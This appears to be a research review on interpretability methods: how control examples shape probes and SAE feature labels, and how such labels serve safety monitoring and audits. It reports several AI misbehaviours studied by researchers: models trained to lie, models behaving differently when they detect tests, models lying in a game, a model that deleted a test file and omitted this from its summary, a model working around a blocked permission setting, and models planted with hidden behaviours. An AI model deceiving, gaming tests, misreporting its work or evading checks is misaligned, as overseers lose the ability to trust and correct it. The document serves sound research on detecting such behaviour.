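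Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie without any instruction in the prompt. One family of models assumes that the user is a woman, or a man, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. As controls, they asked about things the model really doesn't know, such as the user's age or hair colour. Across all the trained models, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 when prompts told models without this training to lie.

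The missing instruction may not fully explain the drop. With the gender instructions in the prompt of an ordinary model, the probe's AUROC was still only 0.68, compared with 0.91 on the main set of prompted lies. In the main set, honest and dishonest answers follow different system prompts. In the gender test, the same system prompt precedes both the lies about gender and the honest answers about hair colour, so detecting the instruction doesn't help a probe tell them apart. The probe may also have trouble with this particular kind of lie. The probe with the follow-up question still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the gender test, so the activations did contain a usable difference.

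### Evaluation awareness and the look of a test

A model that detects a safety test may behave better during the test than in use, so researchers look for features that represent being tested. They usually compare benchmark questions with requests from real users. Benchmark questions often have four lettered options or the layout of a school problem, which real requests rarely have. Layout is an ordinary confounder, since it accompanies the test without being the reason for it. Even so, a feature that responds to layout can be mistaken for one that represents being tested, just as a feature that responds to an instruction to lie can be mistaken for one that represents lying.

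*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) covers all four combinations of purpose (test or ordinary use) and layout (benchmark or conversational). The test questions in benchmark layout came from three standard benchmarks, and the conversational ones were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. Requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, represented ordinary use, and a language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts in each combination that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

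| Training | Benchmark questions | Opening lines from MuTual | User requests | User requests in benchmark layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions against user requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe relied almost entirely on layout to identify tests. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formal language can't explain it either, because the probe almost never classified user requests as tests when only their tone was made academic.

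Another 2026 paper, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, takes the second row as evidence that training on all four groups recovers a genuine signal of context. That seems too generous, because all the user requests, in either layout, came from ShareGPT and none of the test items did. A probe that learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics would produce the same row, which is the control-source bias described earlier. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue also contains little to show that it belongs to a test, so a score of 100% on such lines suggests that the probe recognised the dataset.

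Matching the task avoids much of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but one presents the task as a request for help and the other as a test, for example by mentioning a benchmark. Layout and topic no longer separate the two sides, but the mention of a benchmark still does. As in the "told to lie" problem, the probe may therefore respond to the model being told about a test and miss a test that the model has to recognise for itself.

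Ordinary use also includes more than chats with people. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which has models read transcripts and judge whether they come from a test, dropped one question from an earlier study because it assumed that real use always involves a human. That assumption misclassifies automated traffic, such as a system that sorts emails. Such traffic would make good controls for a probe because it is real use but is often as rigid and impersonal as a benchmark, without anyone having to rewrite it.

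### Comparing the control designs

| Design | What both sides share | What can still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompt, two answers from the model | Everything before the answer | Tone, length or topic of the answers |
| Same prompt, answers inserted by researchers | Everything before the answer | Text the model wouldn't have written |
| Incentives to lie, without instructions | A temptation | Stronger temptation on one side |
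| Risky prompts with good and bad endings | Danger | Different degrees or kinds of danger |
| Same task, presented as a test or as real use | Task and layout | Words that announce the test |

Sampling several answers to the same prompt is the strictest design. The prompt's activations are then identical for the good and bad answers, so only the answers can make a feature differ. This design suits features that respond to lying as it happens, but it can't detect a feature that represents a plan already present in the prompt's activations.

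It is also expensive when the behaviour is rare. If a model lies with probability p on a given prompt, the chance that n answers include both a lie and an honest answer is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model lies on a prompt 10% of the time, 20 sampled answers have an 88% chance of including both a lie and an honest answer. If it lies 1% of the time, the chance is only 18%. The prompts that yield both are also those on which the model sometimes lies and sometimes answers honestly, and its lies there may differ from those it tells every time. Inserting the answers instead of sampling them solves both problems, but the model then processes text it didn't generate.

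Instructed lies are easy to produce in large numbers, so they are useful for finding candidate features. Spontaneous lies are better for checking those features, as Luikham's asymmetry suggests. A candidate that fires on instructed lies but not on spontaneous ones probably responds to the instruction.

The most neglected controls are those in which a risky prompt leads to good behaviour, such as a truthful answer from a company spokesperson, a refusal to help with a crime, or a convincing liar written at a novelist's request. Alpaca contains few such cases, but they will be common when a monitor is in use. A feature that responds to the situation rather than the bad behaviour will raise false alarms on them.

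### When the situation is the concept

Controls can be matched too closely on the situation. In the New Zealand study of 112 deaths, signs of chronic severe asthma were associated with death when controls needed only one admission to qualify, but not when they needed at least two. The stricter requirement in effect matched the controls on severity, which suited a study of fenoterol but would have made them unsuitable for a study of severity.

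The caution feature would lose its label in the same way. It fires on 80% of risky prompts and 1% of safe ones, so with random silent prompts as controls, the odds ratio for "risky prompt" is (800 × 8,910) / (90 × 200) = 396. If the activating examples and the controls are all risky, risk can't appear in the label. The contrast would instead be that 90% of the activating transcripts end well, compared with 40% of the controls, and the explainer might call it a feature for safe answers. That label would describe what tends to follow when the feature fires but omit the risky prompts that trigger it.

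For evaluation awareness, perfect matching would remove the difference the contrast is meant to capture. A model can recognise a test only from cues in its input, such as the layout, an artificial scenario or a missing user. If the controls share every such cue, the two sides differ only in how the researcher intended to use the answers, which no feature can represent. The researcher therefore has to decide which cues belong to the concept. Lettered options are a poor candidate, because a student might paste the same question into a chat. A fictional company whose secrets are implausibly easy to find in the first email is a better candidate.

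The same applies to a feature that means "told to lie". It is a bad lie detector, but it could help someone find prompts that ask a model to deceive its users. Researchers would miss the feature if their only controls were honest answers to instructions to lie, because it fires on those too, and they would mislabel it as "lying" if their only controls were ordinary requests. Controls that include both these honest answers and spontaneous lies, on which the feature doesn't fire, make its meaning clear.

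## Testing a label against other controls

A feature labelled "lying" may actually respond to instructions to lie. Testing the label on honest answers to such instructions would expose the mistake, but most pipelines test labels on whatever inputs are easy to sample. Those test inputs are also control examples, though people who score labels usually call them negatives, and a poor choice of them can give a wrong label a nearly perfect score.

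### How a judge model scores a label

Detection and fuzzing, the two most common scores for text features, both use a language model as a judge. The judge is given the label but not the activations, and it judges whole passages in detection and marked tokens in fuzzing.

EleutherAI's 2024 version of detection used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature didn't activate. The judge received five passages at a time. The score was balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes. Fuzzing used 70 activating passages, 50 with the right tokens marked and 20 with the wrong ones. Simulation, an older method in which a model predicts the activation on every token, needed about 30 times as many prompt tokens.

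Detection and fuzzing don't always agree. For labels made from a random sample of activating passages, EleutherAI found no correlation between the two scores.

A label can also score low because the feature itself is hard to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) test features without any label. They ask people to pick out an intruder from five passages, four of which activate a latent. People were right 64% of the time across 105 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, and a language model's scores ranked the latents in much the same order as people's did. If nobody can find the intruder, a better label is unlikely to help. The intruders come from texts that activate other latents, but some of these SAEs allow 32 active latents on every token, so almost any text qualifies. The intruders are therefore closer to random controls than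 to hard negatives, and people may often spot them by topic.

### Why random controls reward broad labels

The feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" shows what random controls miss. Suppose it fires on 100 snippets in a corpus of a million, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". Another 1,900 snippets contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop", and 3,900 contain "don't" or "won't" followed by another word. The table assumes a judge that applies every label perfectly.

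| Label | Activating snippets caught | Balanced accuracy, random controls | Balanced accuracy, controls with "stop" | Precision in the whole corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stop" | 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 5% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Any word after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 2.5% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

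A label's precision is the share of matching snippets that activate the feature. The label "stop" has a precision of 5%, yet it scores 99.9% against random controls. A set of 20 random controls has a 96% chance of containing no "stop", in which case this label ties with the correct one. The label "stop after don't" falsely matches far fewer snippets but loses 20 points, because every activating snippet it misses lowers its score, while random controls almost never include a false match.

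*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 ways of scoring labels can detect a label that is too broad or too narrow. Its simplest example is a neuron that fires on pets. If raters see only images that activate the neuron, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because every pet is an animal. Precision alone fails to penalize labels that are too narrow, so "dog" scores as well as "pet", because every dog is a pet.

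They turned this into two tests. The first deletes half of a concept's correct annotations at random to imitate a label that is too narrow, and the second adds false annotations to imitate a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. Only five scores did, including F1 and the correlation between concept and activation. AUC failed, as did any score computed on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

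When a concept is rare, adding false annotations can barely change AUC, even if they make up a large share of all the annotations. If 100 inputs in a million show a concept and someone adds 100 false annotations to the correct ones, half of the annotations are now wrong. But the false ones cover only 0.01% of the inputs without the concept, and AUC averages over all of those inputs.

F1 passes when computed on the whole dataset, but it has the same weakness as random controls when half the test examples are activating, as in the test set Meissen and colleagues used.

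### Scores against hard negatives

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address the problem by choosing non-activating sentences that resemble activating ones. They report that these close negatives refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, describes the main bias as favouring recall, because a label's detection score rises when it matches activating text but hardly falls when it also matches other text.

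Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also write each label as a set of components and refine it over several rounds. Both changes improved the labels. Labels split into components suit hard negatives, because a counterexample can refute one component without refuting the others.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides the best figures for the size of the effect. It scores labels for 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models. The hard negatives come from latents with similar decoder directions. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, alternate as explainer and judge. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

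| SAE trained on | Qwen's labels, random controls | Qwen's labels, hard negatives | Mistral's labels, random controls | Mistral's labels, hard negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average of all eight | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

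Hard negatives cut the labels' lead over chance by between 30% and 40%. Qwen's labels look better than the other explainer's against random controls, but not against hard negatives. The judge changes along with the explainer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the explainer's effect.

The choice of controls can change a paper's conclusion. The same study removes one dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE, then tests whether the 100 most important features become easier to label. On Qwen-2.5-7B, with Mistral writing the labels, the score against random controls rises from 0.586 to 0.699, but the score against hard negatives barely changes, from 0.625 to 0.621. GPT-2 shows the same pattern. When Qwen writes the labels, both models improve against both kinds of control, so the benefit may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the random controls alone suggest.

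A label can score low against hard negatives without being too broad. For example, the latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short", because a neighbouring latent has absorbed that word. A judge given the correct label would predict that "short" activates the latent, and the test would mark this as an error. EleutherAI tried neighbouring latents as a source of test examples but put the results in an appendix, because the method did not properly account for latents that fire together.

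The errors that hard negatives can reveal also depend on what the negatives share with the activating examples. In the table for "stop", the label "any word after don't or won't" scores 100% against controls that all contain "stop", even though it leaves out half of the concept. Phrases such as "don't worry" would show this error, but a search for texts about stopping won't find them.

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the choice of negatives is only one reason. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the scoring pipeline in four ways for two models and four scores, including detection and fuzzing. They conclude that the scores don't reflect stable properties of the features, and that pipeline choices account for most of the variation.

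### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly and still fail to distinguish it from other features. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measures it in a public collection of 722 features, hand-labelled by experts, from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The collection has 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features share theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features.

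The short label leaves out differences between these 101 features that the experts recorded in their notes. One fires in algebra, another fires in scientific and coding contexts, and others predict words such as "are" and "were".

McCann also expresses the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among 2^2.85 ≈ 7 equally likely features.

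We can't infer much about SAEs in general from these figures. Nearly all the most common labels in the collection concern grammatical number or gender, so the features are far from a random sample. Many collisions are also harmless, because 60 of the 106 labels used more than once occur in more than one layer, and someone who knows the layer has fewer features to confuse. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more often but hasn't measured this at scale.

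Detection can't reveal a collision, because it examines one feature at a time. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature f, the researcher finds the k features that fire on the most similar sets of texts, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does). For each such neighbour g, the researcher draws pairs of texts:

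- t⁺, on which f fires and g does not
- t⁻, on which g fires and f does not

The judge rates how likely f is to fire on each text, given f's label. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher rating. If "plural nouns" describes f and g equally well, the label gives the judge no reason to rate t⁺ higher, and the score is about 0.5, however well the label does in detection. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method needs 32 pairs per feature.

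The controls for the discrimination score are all hard negatives, and each comes from a named rival feature, so a researcher can see from a low score which two features the label confuses. But Jaccard similarity finds only rivals that often fire on the same texts. A latent for "stop" on road signs would be an excellent rival to the latent for "don't stop", yet the two might never fire on the same short snippet. McCann mentions similar decoder directions as another way to choose rivals and concedes that the choice will change the scores. The discrimination score is still a proposal and has not been tested on a large scale.

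McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too blunt because it lowers an accurate label's score when a similar feature exists in another layer or even another model.

### From a balanced test to the whole corpus

Suppose a label matches 90% of activating inputs and 2% of the others. In a test with 100 of each, it matches 90 activating inputs and 2 others, so its precision appears to be 90/92, or 98%. Now suppose the feature activates on one input in 10,000. A million inputs then include 100 activating ones and 999,900 others. The label matches 90 of the activating inputs and 19,998 of the others, so its precision is 90/20,088, or about 0.4%.

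This is the same problem that makes risks meaningless in a case-control study. Precision is the "risk" of activation among inputs that match the label, and it changes with the share of activating inputs in the sample. The odds ratio is (90 × 98) / (10 × 2) = 441 and balanced accuracy is 94% in both the balanced test and the full corpus. Neither measure reflects the change in precision, which matters to anyone using the label to describe what the feature does across the corpus.

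Random controls can't easily establish high precision for such a rare feature. For even half of this label's matches to be correct, it could match only about one in 11,000 of the other inputs. Confirming that with reasonable confidence would take more than 30,000 random controls with no false matches.

Weighting each test example by the inverse of its sampling rate corrects the bias. In the balanced test, the researcher used all 100 activating inputs, so each counts once. The researcher sampled one in 9,999 of the other inputs, so each of those counts 9,999 times. The weighted precision is 90 / (90 + 2 × 9,999), which is again 0.4%. This estimate is still uncertain, because two false matches in 100 are compatible with a true false-match rate from 0.24% to 7%, which puts the precision between about 0.1% and 4%.

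Weighting also allows a researcher to mix hard negatives with random ones. In the "stop" corpus, a test might include 50 controls from each of three groups:

| Group of controls | Snippets in the corpus | Weight of each control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Stop" in other phrases | 1,900 | 38 |
| "Don't" or "won't" before another word | 3,900 | 78 |
| Everything else | 994,100 | 19,882 |

The label "stop" matches all 50 controls in the top row, which stand for 1,900 snippets, so its estimated precision is 100/2,000, the correct 5%. The same calculation gives the correct 2.5% for the label that leaves out "stop". But if the judge wrongly marks one of the 50 controls in the last row as a match for the perfect label, that label's estimated precision drops from 100% to 0.5%.

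Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, apply this kind of weighting to image neurons. They want the correlation, over a whole dataset, between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in its label. Paying people to check every image would cost about 600 dollars per label. They instead choose some images more often than others, favouring those that activate the neuron strongly and that seem to show the concept according to SigLIP, a cheap image-text model. If uniform sampling would pick an image with probability p and their method picks it with probability q, its contribution h gets the weight p/q. On average the image then adds

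q · (p/q) · h = p · h

which is exactly what it would add under uniform sampling. The method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

Their sampling rule works better for measuring correlation than precision. With the label above and a feature that is either on or off, about 94% of the sampled inputs would activate the feature, leaving few that could show a false match.

Oikarinen and colleagues also account for mistakes by their crowd workers, who were wrong about 13% of the time. If 1% of images show a concept, a single worker's "yes" is right only about 6% of the time, because most yeses come from images without the concept. When two of three workers say yes, a majority vote records the concept as present, but Bayes' rule still gives it only a 6% chance. If all three say yes, the chance is 75%. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the number of ratings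 needed by another factor of five. The calculation assumes that workers' errors are independent, which would probably not be true of a language-model judge asked three times.

Precision is easier to measure by collecting inputs that match the label, running the model on them and counting how many activate the feature. Epidemiologists would call this a cohort study because it starts from the exposure, which here is matching the label. A text search for "stop" would return 100 snippets within seconds, and about five would activate the feature, giving a precision of about 5% without any sampling weights. A text search can't find idioms, so for a label such as "idioms" a judge has to screen the corpus first, and the estimate will leave out any idioms the judge misses.

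### A second control group

Epidemiologists sometimes compare one set of patients with two control groups. The second group is most useful when its likely bias differs from the first group's. Let θ be the true odds ratio, and suppose that selecting the controls multiplies it by k₁ in one group and k₂ in the other. (In the coffee study, this factor was s₀/s₁.) The estimated odds ratios are then θk₁ and θk₂, and their ratio is k₁/k₂.

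Because θ cancels, a disagreement between the two control groups shows that at least one is biased, but not which one. Agreement shows that k₁ and k₂ are equal, which is reassuring only if the two groups would not share a bias. For example, control groups of stomach patients from two hospitals might give the same result because patients in both groups have given up coffee.

Researchers can conclude more when they know the direction of each bias. In the dispute about oestrogens, ordinary controls could make the drug look too dangerous, and examined controls could make it look too safe. If these are the only biases, the true odds ratio lies between the two results. Odds ratios of 6 and 1.5 would then mean that oestrogens do raise the risk, whoever is right about the examinations. Odds ratios of 4 and 1 would leave open whether they have any effect.

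Random controls and hard negatives bias a label in opposite directions. With random controls, the label keeps things that merely appear alongside the concept, as with cats and cartons, while hard negatives can remove parts that the feature needs. A researcher who makes one label with each therefore gets an upper and a lower limit on what the label should include. These limits are rough because an explainer can miss a concept or include an accidental difference.

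| Differs from random controls | Differs from hard negatives | Likely meaning | What to test next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Part of the concept | The same input with this property removed |
| Yes | No | A companion, or a needed part that the hard negatives share | Inputs with the rest of the label but without this property |
| No | Yes | An accident of the close matches | New matches |
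| No | No | Irrelevant, or present in the whole corpus | Inputs from another corpus |

For the carton neuron, "carton" falls in the top row and "cat" in the row below. The neuron that needs both a cat and a carton gives the same two results, so two control groups can't distinguish these neurons without empty cartons.

If a label scores well against random controls but badly against hard negatives, either it is too broad or the hard negatives include hidden cases such as "short". Reading the controls it got wrong will usually reveal which. The label "any word after don't or won't" shows that good scores against both groups aren't enough. Its weakness appears only on inputs that match the label, and a researcher can't look for those until the label exists, so it makes sense to reserve part of the test for them.

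### Edited inputs

Changing "don't stop" to "please stop" or "don't worry" within a sentence tests one half of the label at a time. If the feature no longer activates after either change, the half that was changed matters in that sentence, and differences in topic, author or source can't explain the result. A second control group can only narrow down the explanations, but it covers natural variation that nobody thought to test with an edit. For example, it can include "won't stop" when the researcher has only considered "don't".

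Edits can also change more than intended. Removing the "don't" changes the grammar and perhaps the tone. EleutherAI suggested two systematic kinds of edit for future work: replacing the activating tokens with synonyms, and having a language model rewrite the surrounding words. The token-injection experiments on reasoning features added a suspected cue to ordinary text.

In EleutherAI's generation test, a model sees only the label and writes ten passages that should activate the feature. The score is the number that do. A significant fraction of the labels produced passages that didn't activate the feature. The test resembles the cohort study above but uses invented texts, and the model's writing habits can bias it. If a feature responds only to "don't stop" but is labeled "stop", the model might happen to write "don't stop" every time, and the overly broad label would pass.

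### Labelling agents

Some recent systems give these tools to a language model, which chooses what to test. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the results. Starting with several explanations should help with features that have more than one meaning.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent after checking the labels that *Delphi* wrote for 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B and judging 19 of them inadequate. Their agent can write inputs that should activate the feature, inputs that shouldn't, pairs that differ in a single element, and adversarial inputs meant to disprove its current hypothesis. To test its hypothesis that the word "video" triggered one feature, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. These didn't activate the feature, and the agent concluded that the feature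 responds to recorded evidence.

They then scored 27 features with labels from three sources. Like the agent, the human experts could test prompts and change the feature's activation. The embedding score uses a text-embedding model instead of a judge.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
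| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| *Delphi* | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

At face value, searching for counterexamples did not improve the scores, and the experts did worst. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scores have a ceiling, possibly set by the quality of the SAE's features, though they call the evidence weak.

One of their examples points at least as much to a problem with the judge. *Delphi* labelled a feature "the phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, and scored 59%. Every passage that fits the shorter label also fits the longer one, so a judge that applied both correctly would catch at least as many activating passages with the expert's. "Thus far" and "to date" are too rare in random text for false matches to lower the score by almost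 40 points. The judge probably had trouble applying the longer label. The embedding scores fit this explanation, because embedding scoring doesn't involve applying the label as a rule, and the experts' labels score less than two points lower on it.

The scores also shaped the agent's behaviour. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times and gained two percentage points. It seldom used its tool for altering the feature's activation because the results didn't raise the score. Yet about 15% of the features the researchers examined are better described by their effect on the model's output. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and *Delphi*.

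An agent rewarded for its score on easy controls has little reason to look for hard ones. Adding the counterexamples it finds to the test set would give it a reason, but only if a separate process also adds some. Otherwise, the agent could protect its label by searching badly. The test would also need a judge that can apply a label with qualifications.

Cost limits the use of such agents. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling a million features would cost at least $390,000. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues produces a million labels for about $200. At these prices, agents make sense for a few hundred features that someone plans to rely on, after a cheaper method has labelled the rest.

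## What removed and retained concepts cost in safety work

People who check AI models for safety use feature labels mainly in auditing and monitoring. An auditor searches the labels for words such as "deception" and examines the matching features. A monitor is a program that raises an alarm when a chosen feature fires while the model is in use. The label usually determines whether people include a feature in the monitor and how they interpret its alarms, though it doesn't affect when the feature fires.

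Controls can remove a concept from a label or leave it in, and either result can be right or wrong.

| Outcome | Example | Auditor who searches labels | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rightly removed | "Polite tone" leaves the label of a feature for lying | Fewer irrelevant results | Staff check an alarm for a lie, not for politeness |
| Wrongly removed | "Lying" leaves the label because every control also contained a lie | The search misses the feature | Nobody installs the feature, so it catches nothing |
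| Rightly kept | "Lying" stays in the label of a feature that responds to lies | The search finds it | Alarms point to lies |
| Wrongly kept | "Lying" stays in the label of a feature that responds to instructions to lie | Time spent on a false lead | Alarms on honest refusals, silence on uninstructed lies |

When an auditor is searching for features, wrongly removing a word from an explanation does more harm than wrongly keeping one. The auditor can test a feature with a wrongly kept word and discard it, but a wrongly removed word leaves nothing to test. In a monitor, wrongly keeping a word is at least as harmful as wrongly removing one, because the monitor's owners believe it covers a behaviour it can't detect.

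Some projects already filter features by label in bulk. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a language model each feature's published label and asks whether it relates to safety, with deception and emotional manipulation among the suggested categories. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a similar question produced a list of 11,470 features. If the relevant word has been removed from a feature's label, the feature will probably fail such a filter, regardless of what it responds to. Checking a list that long is affordable, at about $4,500 to $19,500 based on the prices of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.

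### Features labelled "deception" and models that deceive

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels can be trusted. Each model played a party game as the secret leader of one faction. The other players demanded to know the model's side, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

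The researchers then looked at features of Google's Gemma 2 with machine-written labels. Four did not activate during most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

The four labels may still accurately describe text about deception. But a feature that fires on a novel's account of a betrayal won't necessarily fire when a model lies about its faction. Random controls rarely contain either kind of text, so they can't show whether a feature responds to the topic of deception or to lying itself. Honest news reports about liars would distinguish the two, because only a feature for the topic would fire on them.

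DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying, although the same procedure worked on a feature for bananas. This is limited evidence against the labels, because a label made from inputs describes what activates a feature and may not describe what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates on text about business competition and makes the model produce words about war, as in "trade war". A feature could likewise activate on deception without causing the model to deceive.

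The search may also have missed the best candidates. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for the same Llama model. The SAE came from Goodfire, the company that also supplied the tool for the steering tests. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the SAE's 65,536 latents, and they suggest that the other labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features from the set.

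Lim, Leow and Chia had more success with steering in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026). They used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that reproduce what a layer computes from its input. Their 100 prompts gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret key, told it to keep the key hidden, and then asked for it. When they turned down two features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", the model revealed the key in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning down other pairs of features from the same group had this effect in 45.8% of cases on average.

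However, the model was following an instruction to keep a secret, and the researchers had found the features by tracing connections from prompt words such as "hidden" and "private". Turning these features down may simply have weakened the instruction, another case of confounding by indication. Turning up the ten most frequent features should have made the model more secretive, but it revealed the key in half the cases where it had previously withheld it. So some of the effect may come from strong steering disrupting the answer.

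*Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the safety report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more realistic case. A feature labelled "concealed/hidden/covert" was among five that fired while the model wrote a workaround for a blocked permission setting. Anyone who wanted to use this feature in a monitor would first have to count how often it fires on harmless code with hidden files or private variables.

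### Wrong labels and missing features

If a search for "deception" finds no feature that fires on lies, the labels may be wrong, or the SAE may have no such feature. Better controls can help only with wrong labels. One way to tell the difference is to train a probe on all the SAE's latents, ignoring the feature labels, and compare it with a probe on the model's original activations. If the SAE probe does much worse, the SAE has probably lost information needed to detect lies.

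The results so far conflict. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that the two kinds of probe detect lies about equally well in Gemma 2 27B. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that ordinary probes were clearly better at detecting harmful requests disguised by new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that the SAE learned the concept badly.

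In the discussion of that work, Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that even a perfect set of features might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. A member of the team replied that if SAE features do clearly worse than a probe, that still suggests the SAE missed the right concepts. The reply seems fair for this task, but the two studies used different models and looked for different things, so neither settles whether SAEs usually contain a usable feature for deception.

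Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where an SAE probably lacked a relevant feature. Asked to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files, the model deleted one and didn't mention this in its summary. A tool that translates activations into sentences produced descriptions of a grader on about 10% of the tokens. The researchers found an SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and they suspect that their SAE was too small to learn one. If so, no choice of controls could have produced a label for grader awareness.

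Changing the SAE's training data may help with such gaps. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* added 327 million tokens of safety-related text to the mixture. On one dataset, the number of features that met a separate criterion for safety relevance rose from 54,390 to 58,729.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reported features for deception, power-seeking and dangerous information, but stressed that it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety. Audits of models with known flaws can test whether such features are useful.

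In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

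With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the target to continue. Labels of active SAE features helped little overall for any type of target.

The labels did help in some cases. On one model trained to criticise AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 after it received labels about governance and regulation, though three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. On a model that cheats at programming tests, the SAE produced a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, a problem that better labels alone would not have fixed.

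The SAE tool listed the most active features on 50 general prompts but did not compare them with the original model's features, so it tested labels without any contrast between models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used such a contrast but no SAE features. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and averaged the difference in activations on the first five tokens. Each text served as its own control, so only the training could explain a difference.

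For a model trained to love cats, the difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across 33 fine-tuned models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The researchers suspect that the traces are so clear because the training data were uniform. Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed them. An undesirable tendency that develops during broad training would probably be much harder to find this way.

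Other models can also serve as controls. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one SAE on four models together, used it to reconstruct a fifth model's activations, and trained a second SAE on what the first failed to reconstruct. They had planted three odd objectives, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six cases. The method suits peculiarities of a single model, but it can overmatch at the level of whole models. If all five models flatter their users, the shared SAE will probably capture flattery and leave little of it for the second SAE to find.

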